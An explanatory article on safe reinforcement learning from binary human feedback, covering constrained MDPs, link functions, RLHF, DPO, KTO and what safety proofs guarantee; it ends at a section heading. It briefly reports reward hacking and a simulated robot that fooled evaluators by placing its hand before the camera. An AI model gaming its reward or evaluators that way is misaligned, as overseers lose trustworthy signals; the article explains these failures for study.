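# Learning from human preferences with binary feedback: what provably safe reinforcement learning can guarantee

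## Reinforcement learning, human feedback and safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers usually write the scoring rule, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Researchers then have people judge the agent's behaviour, often by saying which of two behaviours is better or whether an action was safe. This is called *binary feedback* because each answer has only two options. Some of this research includes proofs about safety, for instance that the agent never takes an unsafe action while it learns, or that its average harm stays below a limit.

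### The basic terms

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, explain their problem with a robot that learns to vacuum a house and must not roll off a staircase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate the same worry, that exploratory moves can have very bad results.

At every step the robot is in a *state*, which is roughly what its sensors register about its position and the floor around it. It chooses an *action*: forward, turn, stand still. The house then determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance, since a wheel can slip. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, the number of steps in it is the *horizon* $H$, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is the *trajectory*. After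 each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number $r(s,a)$, here perhaps the area of floor it has just cleaned. Because chance enters, the same policy can produce many different trajectories, so theorists judge a policy $\pi$ by its average total reward, its *value*:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

Some papers instead let the run go on forever and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite.

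At the start, the robot does not know how the house responds to its actions or, in most versions of the problem, what reward they bring. It has to learn by trying things out, which is dangerous in a house with a staircase. Part of the literature therefore adds a stricter requirement, *safety during training*, which means that the agent's actions must also be safe while it is still learning.

### Why the safety limit stands apart from the reward

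A designer can penalise the robot for falling down the stairs, but has to know the chance of a fall beforehand to work out how large the penalty should be. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per square metre, the strip of floor along the top step is worth 10 points, and cleaning that strip carries a 5% chance of a fall. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected loss is 5 points, so the policy with the highest value still cleans the strip. The penalty has to exceed 200 before the robot does better by leaving the strip alone, and that figure would be different in a house with a larger landing.

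Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing at all. Even a well-chosen penalty shapes only the policy at the end of training and does nothing about falls during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about a collision penalty of −100 and adds that the agent's estimate of future reward may extrapolate badly to situations it has not met. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, typically reproduces a limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties can do so with finite weights, under extra conditions.

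The usual alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Next to the reward it has a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which the designer measures separately. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the *safety limit*, which a person chooses. If the cost is 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, $d = 0.01$ allows one fall per hundred episodes on average. A policy that meets every limit is a *feasible policy*, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the most reward. Some papers turn the sign round. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure harmlessness instead of cost and require its expected discounted total, $V_g(\pi)$,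 to be at least $b$. The difference $V_g(\pi) - b$ is the *constraint margin*. When it is negative, the policy breaks the limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning can still use a penalty, as the self-driving car example in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates. The engineer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the penalty for collisions until the car meets that rate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer instead sets the penalty once, with no assurance that the resulting collision rate will be acceptable.

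*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, lists several practical objections to constraints. A fixed penalty leaves the ordinary training pipeline unchanged and is often a serviceable baseline, whereas constrained training of neural networks can oscillate or even diverge. For a mild preference, such as quiet vacuuming, these may well be sufficient reasons to use a penalty. For the staircase in the example above, the designer would still have to guess how large the penalty should be.

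A CMDP usually limits the average cost per episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the most popular formulations and attributes its popularity to expected cost having the same mathematical structure as expected reward. But a limit of 0.01 falls per episode on average still permits falls. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) argue in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that such a limit does not suit applications where one violation may be a catastrophe. They instead require that, with high probability, all the actions in an episode are safe, which a proof about the average does not guarantee.

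A deeper objection is that somebody has to write the cost function, and it can be wrong in all the ways a reward can. A critic may therefore say that constraints only move the problem of matching an agent's behaviour to its user's intentions from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that learned prohibitions carry over between tasks better than learned goals do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

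### Why people give one-bit answers

Few researchers in this line of work ask people to rate the danger of each robot movement from 0 to 10. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Their contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer. For safety, Bennett and colleagues argue that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" is more natural for a person to give than a number.

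A binary answer does carry less information than a numerical one. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) let people answer with any value between 0 and 1, because a choice between two clips does not show how much better the chosen one is. Bennett and colleagues use a simple linear rule to illustrate the geometric side of this lost information for safety labels. If the same rule applied to the staircase, danger would fall off in a straight line with distance from the edge, and a handful of numerical ratings, even slightly noisy ones, would let the robot work out where the danger begins. From the labels "safe at 60 centimetres" and "unsafe at 10", it would learn only that the boundary lies somewhere in between, even if both labels are correct.

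The proofs and training methods use three kinds of answer. In a *comparison*, a person picks the better or less harmful of two trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds and also let them answer that the clips were equally good or impossible to compare, so the feedback was not strictly binary.

A *safety label on one action* records whether that action is safe in a particular state, such as whether "forward" is safe when the top step is 5 centimetres ahead. The label depends on the state as well as the action, since "forward" is harmless in the middle of the kitchen. Bennett and colleagues let the robot request these labels only between episodes and only for states it has already observed, so the owner doesn't have to watch it.

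A *safety label on a whole trajectory* is a single judgment of an entire run. The person has far fewer questions to answer than if they labeled each action, and for some tasks this is the only natural kind of label. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. Anyone can check whether the clothes ended up folded, but it is hard to design a sensible reward for each movement. But an "unsafe" label does not identify which of the $H$ actions was to blame.

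A comparison cannot replace a safety label, because one trajectory can be better than another even when both are unsafe. Liu and colleagues therefore collect both kinds of feedback. Their evaluators pick which of two trajectories is more helpful and which is more harmless, and also judge whether a single trajectory is harmless. They point out that this last judgement amounts to comparing the trajectory with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the safety limit.

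### The link function

People are not consistent, and two trajectories of nearly equal quality will split opinion. Theorists model this with a hidden score $R(\tau)$ for each trajectory $\tau$ and a *link function* $\sigma$, an assumed curve that turns a difference of scores into the probability of an answer:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)\big).$$

The curve rises steadily and passes through one half at zero, so equal scores mean a coin toss. The most common choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952:

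$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_0)} + e^{R(\tau_1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0))}}.$$

A score difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring trajectory, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference in points to predict the chance of winning. The formula follows if the person perceives each score with an added random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, the probit.

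The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix the zero point that a safety limit requires. For safety labels, theorists instead apply a link function to a single score. Liu and colleagues set the probability of the answer "harmless" to $\sigma(R_g(\tau) - b)$, where $R_g(\tau)$ is the harmlessness of the trajectory and $b$ is the required minimum. Wachi and colleagues do the same for a single action. Their score is a weighted sum of known features of the state and the action (for the robot, say, its speed and its distance from the edge), and the learner must find the weights.

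The link function also makes noisy answers informative. If 73% of many answers favour one trajectory, the learner can invert the Bradley–Terry curve to infer a score difference of 1. This works only if the curve is right. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human error does not vanish even when the better clip is obvious. Under their version, a difference of 1 gives about 71% agreement, and agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. A learner that applied the plain Bradley–Terry formula to such answers would infer from 95% agreement that the difference was about 3, when it might be 30. Bennett and colleagues use no link function and assume that every label is correct.

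### From the first experiments to the first proofs

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from comparisons, an older idea, to Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one of their tasks, in which a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of a person's time. In another, a robot that was meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. In May 2021 Chatterji and colleagues proved that an agent can learn from one yes-or-no label per episode if a logistic link function generates the labels. The total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the average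 shortfall shrinks towards zero. The labels stood for success, and the theorem contains no safety limit. That November, *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) proved safety at every step for an agent whose safety values follow a link-function model. The paper describes noisy numerical readings, but Wachi and colleagues later classed the method as one that can also handle binary feedback. In 2022 Bennett and colleagues introduced SABRE, an algorithm for error-free safety labels on single actions. It works even if the agent does not know in advance where its actions lead, but it needs a policy that the designer knows to be safe in every state. In 2024 Wachi and colleagues replaced that requirement with other assumptions, including a known cautious policy under which the state changes only a little at each step. By 2026 Liu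 and colleagues had proved convergence under a limit on average harm, with comparisons and trajectory labels as the only feedback.

### What "provably" means

Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their agent is certain never to take an unsafe action during training. The safety guarantee depends on two assumptions in particular. *Realizability* means that the true safety rule is among the candidate rules the learner considers. The agent must also have a *known safe policy*, such as standing still. Suppose that every candidate rule for a household robot near stairs depends only on distance from the edge, but a wet floor makes a distance unsafe that is safe when dry. The proof is still valid, but realizability does not hold in this house, so the robot may go down the stairs. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on these assumptions a major limitation.

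Other theorems add a *confidence level*, written $1 - \delta$. Wachi and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every state the agent visits is safe. They set $\delta$ to 0.05 in their grid-world experiment, so the theorem allows for an unsafe state in one run out of twenty even when all its assumptions hold. The agent took no unsafe actions in that experiment. The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a set of states the designer knows to be safe, that the link function is correct, and that each action leads to one fixed next state, which the agent knows in advance. A robot whose wheels slip on the landing violates the last assumption, and choosing a smaller $\delta$ does not fix this.

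## Training from comparisons and from yes-or-no labels

The best-known training methods for binary feedback come from work on language models, where the terms from the vacuuming robot example apply with little change. The prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the simplest version, the episode ends after one response. Developers first *pretrain* the model on a large body of text and then usually apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. They then train it on comparisons or labels. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to limit how far this training moves the policy.

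### Fitting a reward model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns the comparisons into a reward function and then trains the policy on it. In OpenAI's 2017 version, the agent starts by acting at random, and a person compares two clips of its behaviour. The program finds the reward function that best explains the person's answers and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. It then asks the person to compare the pairs of clips it is most uncertain about, and the cycle repeats. In the backflip task, the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours.

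For language models, developers usually collect the comparisons beforehand. Each record holds a prompt, the response $y_w$ that the person preferred and the response $y_l$ that lost. A neural network $r_\phi$, the *reward model*, learns to score responses by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve. If the network puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31, and if it puts it 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the total amounts to choosing the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable, which statisticians call *maximum likelihood*.

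The policy then trains against the fitted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences between them are penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses of the kind that the reference policy produces. Its scores may be wrong for other responses, and a policy that maximises those scores will learn to give the responses that the reward model overrates, which is called *reward hacking*. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring response every time.

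*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure as complex and often unstable. It involves training several language models, and the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout reinforcement learning.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues remove the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The penalised objective above has an exact solution,

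$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one has a reward 1 point higher, the best policy gives that one $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often, which is 7.4 times at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is hard to use directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

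$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the probability of a response under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the reference policy. What remains is a loss in terms of this ratio alone:

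$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which uses $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ in place of the reward. If training starts from the reference policy, this quantity is initially zero for every response, and each pair has a loss of 0.69. Every update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is strong when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and weakens as the preferred response's implied reward rises above the other's. Its weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 when the gap is 3 points. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

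The anchor can also preserve behaviour that most people reject. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, consider a prompt with two responses, $a$ and $b$, where a majority $p$ of the answers favour $a$. They prove that the optimal DPO policy still gives $b$ more often whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x).$$

When 60% of the answers favor $a$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives $b$ more often than $a$ once the reference policy is about 58 times as likely to give $b$ as $a$. If $a$ is a refusal and $b$ is a set of dangerous instructions, a policy can be exactly optimal for DPO and still give the instructions more often than the refusal. RLHF with the same $\beta$ and the same fitted rewards has the same optimum, so the problem comes from the objective they share.

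### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

DPO cannot use a thumbs-down on a single response, because its loss needs a pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation*, or KTO, for such data. The name refers to *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles: they measure an outcome against a reference point and feel a loss more than a gain of the same size. KTO needs only a label, "desirable" or "undesirable", for each response. With $\rho_\theta$ the same ratio of probabilities as in DPO, and

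$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \rho_\theta(x,y), \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

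The weight $\lambda_y$ equals $\lambda_D$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. Training pushes $r_\theta$ above $z_0$ for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. If the policy raises the probability of desirable responses crudely, it also moves away from the reference policy, which raises $z_0$, so the loss does not improve. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt.

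KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 2023 and 2024. After training on the same comparisons, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. In another test, KTO used only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred KTO's responses to a set of example responses 63.1% of the time, and DPO's 60.0% of the time. The margins of error were close to 4 points each, so this test mainly shows that KTO could match DPO with less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, and expect DPO to do better on comparisons with little noise and few contradictions.

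KTO does not treat a "desirable" label as a safety label. Its reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved during training and is unrelated to any limit set by a designer. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight, but this is a fixed penalty and has the usual drawbacks of one. Their experiments also turned each comparison into two labels, desirable for the winner and undesirable for the loser. They call this assumption naive, and it could seriously harm safety because when both responses are harmful, the policy is still trained toward the less harmful one.

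The loss levels off when $r_\theta$ is far from $z_0$ in either direction, so such examples have almost no influence on the update. This protects the policy from mislabelled data, since a "desirable" response that the policy strongly disfavours may have the wrong label. But it also creates a further risk, because an undesirable response that has become far more likely than under the reference policy receives almost no correction.

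### Use in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons are still a standard part of language-model training, but for much of the work they are no longer the main part. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual stages after pretraining. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and reinforcement learning then doesn't need people to judge each response. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing such checks over RLHF because every prompt had an unambiguous check, so training didn't need a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work.

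Developers still use reward models where no program can check quality. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts RLHF last so that the policy has less time to exploit a faulty reward. It trained the policy on 75,815 prompts from a public set of human comparisons, but it took the scores from an existing open reward model and did not use the set's human labels in training the policy. It left out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response satisfied them. *Ministral 3* (2026) also ends with preferences, using an online DPO stage in which a reward model scores fresh responses from the policy. The developers remove the policy's written reasoning before scoring, so the reward model judges only the final answer. In both recipes, a reward model supplies the judgements during training, and its errors add to those in the original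 human labels.

It is harder to establish how widely KTO is used. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming, and *ToolRec* (2026) adapts it to suggest queries in assistants that run on phones or similar devices. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing word by word. All three are research papers, and none shows how many deployed models use KTO.

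### When a fitted reward can be trusted

A reward model can predict comparisons well and still mislead the policy that maximises it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(s,a)$, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner has $n$ comparisons and estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. Leaving out a small correction term, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

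$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the range of possible reward differences. The slope is 0.20 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so the bound requires almost 900 times as many comparisons when rewards can differ by up to 5 as when they can differ by up to 1. Where the curve is flat, people nearly always give the same answer, so each answer carries little information.

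The subscript $\Sigma$ on the left means that the theorem bounds the error only along the feature differences that appeared in the comparisons. If nobody compared a wet floor with a dry one, the weight for wetness can be completely wrong without violating the bound.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which this ruins the policy:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
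| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ many times, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once. The person making that single comparison has a 27% chance of picking $a_2$, the worse action. If so, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, although the true weight is −1. The policy then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 point against the best action, $a_4$. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ don't correct the weight, because the two actions share the first feature. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 no matter how many times people compare them.

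The remedy is *pessimism*. The learner considers all weights reasonably consistent with the answers and rates each policy by its lowest value under any of them. One comparison leaves the first weight very uncertain, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ get very low ratings. The second weight is well known because $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in that feature. With enough data the learner chooses $a_4$, even though $a_4$ never appeared in a comparison.

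In general, the pessimistic policy's lost reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the data cover the features of the best policy's actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In their simulations of the four-action case, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights became more accurate in the $\Sigma$ measure, but the resulting policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

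The method does not carry over directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty for leaving the reference policy as a rough substitute, since it also keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Their bound for nonlinear rewards contains an error term that does not vanish as the data grow, and they leave removing it as an open problem. The main theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often keep training them along with the reward.

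Newer proofs avoid some of these difficulties by dropping the reward model. Liu and colleagues use the answers directly to estimate how the policy should change, and their convergence proof does not require the reward to be linear. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also works without a reward model. These two proofs do include limits on harm. They are more general but need other assumptions, including finitely many states and actions and a link function that the learner knows.

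Zhu and colleagues' theorem has no such limit. It bounds the lost reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[r(s,\pi^*(s)) - r(s,\hat\pi(s))\big],$$

which is an average over prompts. A loss of 0.01 could mean that every response is very slightly worse than the best one. It could also mean that one response in a hundred is worse by a full point, and that this is the response that hurts someone. Even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about harm if the best policy for the reward is itself harmful.

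### Why comparisons cannot locate a limit

One possible fix is to ask people which of two trajectories is less harmful and fit a cost model to their answers in the same way. This model ranks trajectories by harm, but it does not show which ones exceed the limit.

Suppose two trajectories have costs of 4 and 6, and the safety limit is 5, so only the first is within the limit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person judges the first less harmful with probability $\sigma(6-4) = 88\%$. Subtracting 3 from both costs would put both trajectories within the limit, and adding 3 would put both over it, but the probability would stay at 88% because the difference between the costs is the same. This holds for any number of trajectories, since adding a constant to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. Even a million comparisons would therefore leave all three cases equally plausible.

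The ambiguity is even greater for language models, because people compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions produce the same comparison probabilities if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. Knowing the true cost of one response to one prompt would therefore not determine the costs for any other prompt.

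They also show that such a shift leaves the best policy under the penalised objective unchanged, so it does not affect RLHF or DPO. The shift can matter when average cost is limited. Suppose the limit is 5. A policy that produces the trajectories with estimated costs 4 and 6 equally often has an estimated average of 5 and just meets the limit. If the true costs are 5 and 7, the true average is 6 and the policy exceeds the limit.

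Developers often fix the constant by convention. Some shift the reward model's scores so that they average zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights $\theta$ to sum to zero. Either convention makes the estimate unique but adds no information about harm, so a cost model adjusted this way may still place the limit anywhere.

Comparisons are enough for a limit that requires the new policy to cause no more harm on average than the current one over the same prompts, because the constants that comparisons leave unknown cancel. However, this limit still allows as much average harm as the current policy causes. A designer who wants to forbid a definite level of harm has to tell the learner where that level is.

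### A safety label as a comparison with the limit

Comparisons would reveal the limit if one trajectory in every pair had a cost of exactly 5. Nobody has to produce such a trajectory, because the imaginary one that Liu and colleagues read into every safety label does the same job. Call it $\tau_v$. In terms of cost, with $c(\tau_v) = d$, the probability of the label "safe" is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(c(\tau_v) - c(\tau)\big) = \sigma\big(d - c(\tau)\big).$$

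The constant no longer drops out, because the imaginary trajectory keeps its cost of 5 when the others shift. The three cases above now look different:

| True costs | Within the limit of 5 | First judged less harmful | First labelled "safe" | Second labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | both | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| 4 and 6 | only the first | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| 7 and 9 | neither | 88% | 12% | 2% |

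Liu and colleagues let the link function for labels differ in shape from the one for comparisons, as long as neither becomes so flat that the learner cannot invert it. If there are several limits, such as on toxicity and privacy breaches, Chen and colleagues collect a separate label for each.

The construction works only if the person imagines the right trajectory. If a cautious evaluator's threshold is a cost of 4, she will label a trajectory with that cost "safe" half the time. A learner that assumes her threshold is 5 will infer that the trajectory's cost is 5, and more labels from her will not correct the error.

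### From answers to scores

To learn how far a trajectory lies from the limit, the learner asks many people and inverts the link function. Suppose 64 people judge the same trajectory and 48 of them answer "safe". The observed frequency is $\hat p = 0.75$, and the inverse of the Bradley–Terry curve gives

$$\hat x = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The estimated cost is therefore 1.10 below the limit.

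With 64 independent answers, a true frequency of $p = 0.75$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/64} \approx 0.054$. The inversion multiplies a small error by the slope of the inverse curve, $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 5.3 here. The standard error of the score is then

$$\text{SE}(\hat x) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{64\,p(1-p)}} \approx 0.29,$$

so the true score probably lies between 0.5 and 1.7. The trajectory is almost certainly on the safe side.

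The estimate is less accurate for a much safer trajectory. If 99% of people would call it safe, the true score is $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$ and the standard error rises to about 1.26. Even this understates the error, because all 64 answers are "safe" with probability $0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$, and the estimate is then $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite. A single "unsafe" among the 64 gives 4.14, and two give 3.43.

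For a single trajectory this hardly matters, because when all 64 answers agree there is little doubt about which side of the limit it is on. With 64 answers, the standard error is smallest at the limit, where it is about 0.25. That is still large for trajectories near the limit, because a score of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero only after about 1,600 answers.

An algorithm cannot calculate with infinite scores. Liu and colleagues avoid them by capping scores at their known maximum. If each step contributes between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, no total exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the maximum is 5, which corresponds to a frequency of 99.3%, so the learner gives any higher frequency a score of 5. Chen and colleagues instead extend the inverse curve beyond that point along its tangent, which gives 64 out of 64 a score of about 6. No trajectory can reach that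 score, but the tangent removes the kink that a cut-off creates, which lets them prove a better bound on the average error, or bias. With $M$ answers per trajectory, their bias bound shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, while the error bound available with a cut-off shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

However, the constant in front of $1/M$ is very large for the Bradley–Terry curve. With a maximum score of 5 and 64 answers per trajectory, the bound on the bias is about 44, which is useless because scores cannot exceed 5. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 28,000 answers per trajectory. The actual bias may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum score is 100 and the bound is vastly larger. A flatter link function would help, but the learner may assume one only if people's answers really do depend that weakly on the score.

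The order of the calculation also matters when the limit applies to an average. Take three equally likely trajectories with scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −5 relative to the limit. Their average is −0.67, so the policy breaks the limit. People call each of the first two safe 82% of the time and the third less than 1% of the time, so 55% of all answers are "safe". Applying the inverse of the link function to that pooled frequency gives a score of +0.19, which wrongly implies that the policy meets the limit. The error arises because the link function is nearly flat at very low scores, so the pooled frequency would hardly change if the third trajectory were even worse. Chen and colleagues have several evaluators label each trajectory, convert each trajectory's frequency of "safe" answers into a score, and then average the scores.

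## What a safety guarantee can promise

Even with an accurate score for every trajectory, a proof that a learner's policy is safe doesn't by itself tell the owner of the vacuuming robot whether it can fall down the stairs. That depends on what the proof limits (each action, the whole episode, the average harm or the worst outcomes), which policies it covers, how certain the result is, and whether "harm" means true harm or only the output of a fitted model. Published guarantees differ on all four points, and those that are strong on one are often weak on another.

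### From one action to a whole episode

Let the robot take 50 steps per episode, and let each step be safe with probability 99%, whatever happened earlier. The chance that the whole episode is safe is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

so about two episodes in five contain an unsafe action. To make the whole episode safe with probability 99%, each step needs a probability of $0.99^{1/50} \approx 0.9998$. That allows one unsafe action in about 5,000 instead of one in 100.

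Multiplying the per-step probabilities is valid only if each step has a 99% chance of being safe given that all earlier steps were safe. If we know only that 1% of all episodes go wrong at each of the 50 steps, the share of safe episodes could be anywhere from 50%, if different episodes go wrong at each step, to 99%, if the same ones do. Even in the worst case, making 99% of episodes safe requires a failure rate of 0.02% per step (1% divided by 50), almost the same as the rate given by multiplication.

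The stricter requirement keeps the robot much further from danger. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, it raises the minimum score for each action from 4.6 to 8.5.

A guarantee for single steps has another weakness, which is that the agent can run out of safe actions. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. No action is safe any more, although pressing the accelerator may have been harmless each time the driver did it. Their requirement that a whole episode be safe therefore looks ahead from every step $t$ to the last step, $T$:

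$$\Pr\big(\text{actions } t, t+1, \dots, T \text{ are all safe}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

### What an average hides

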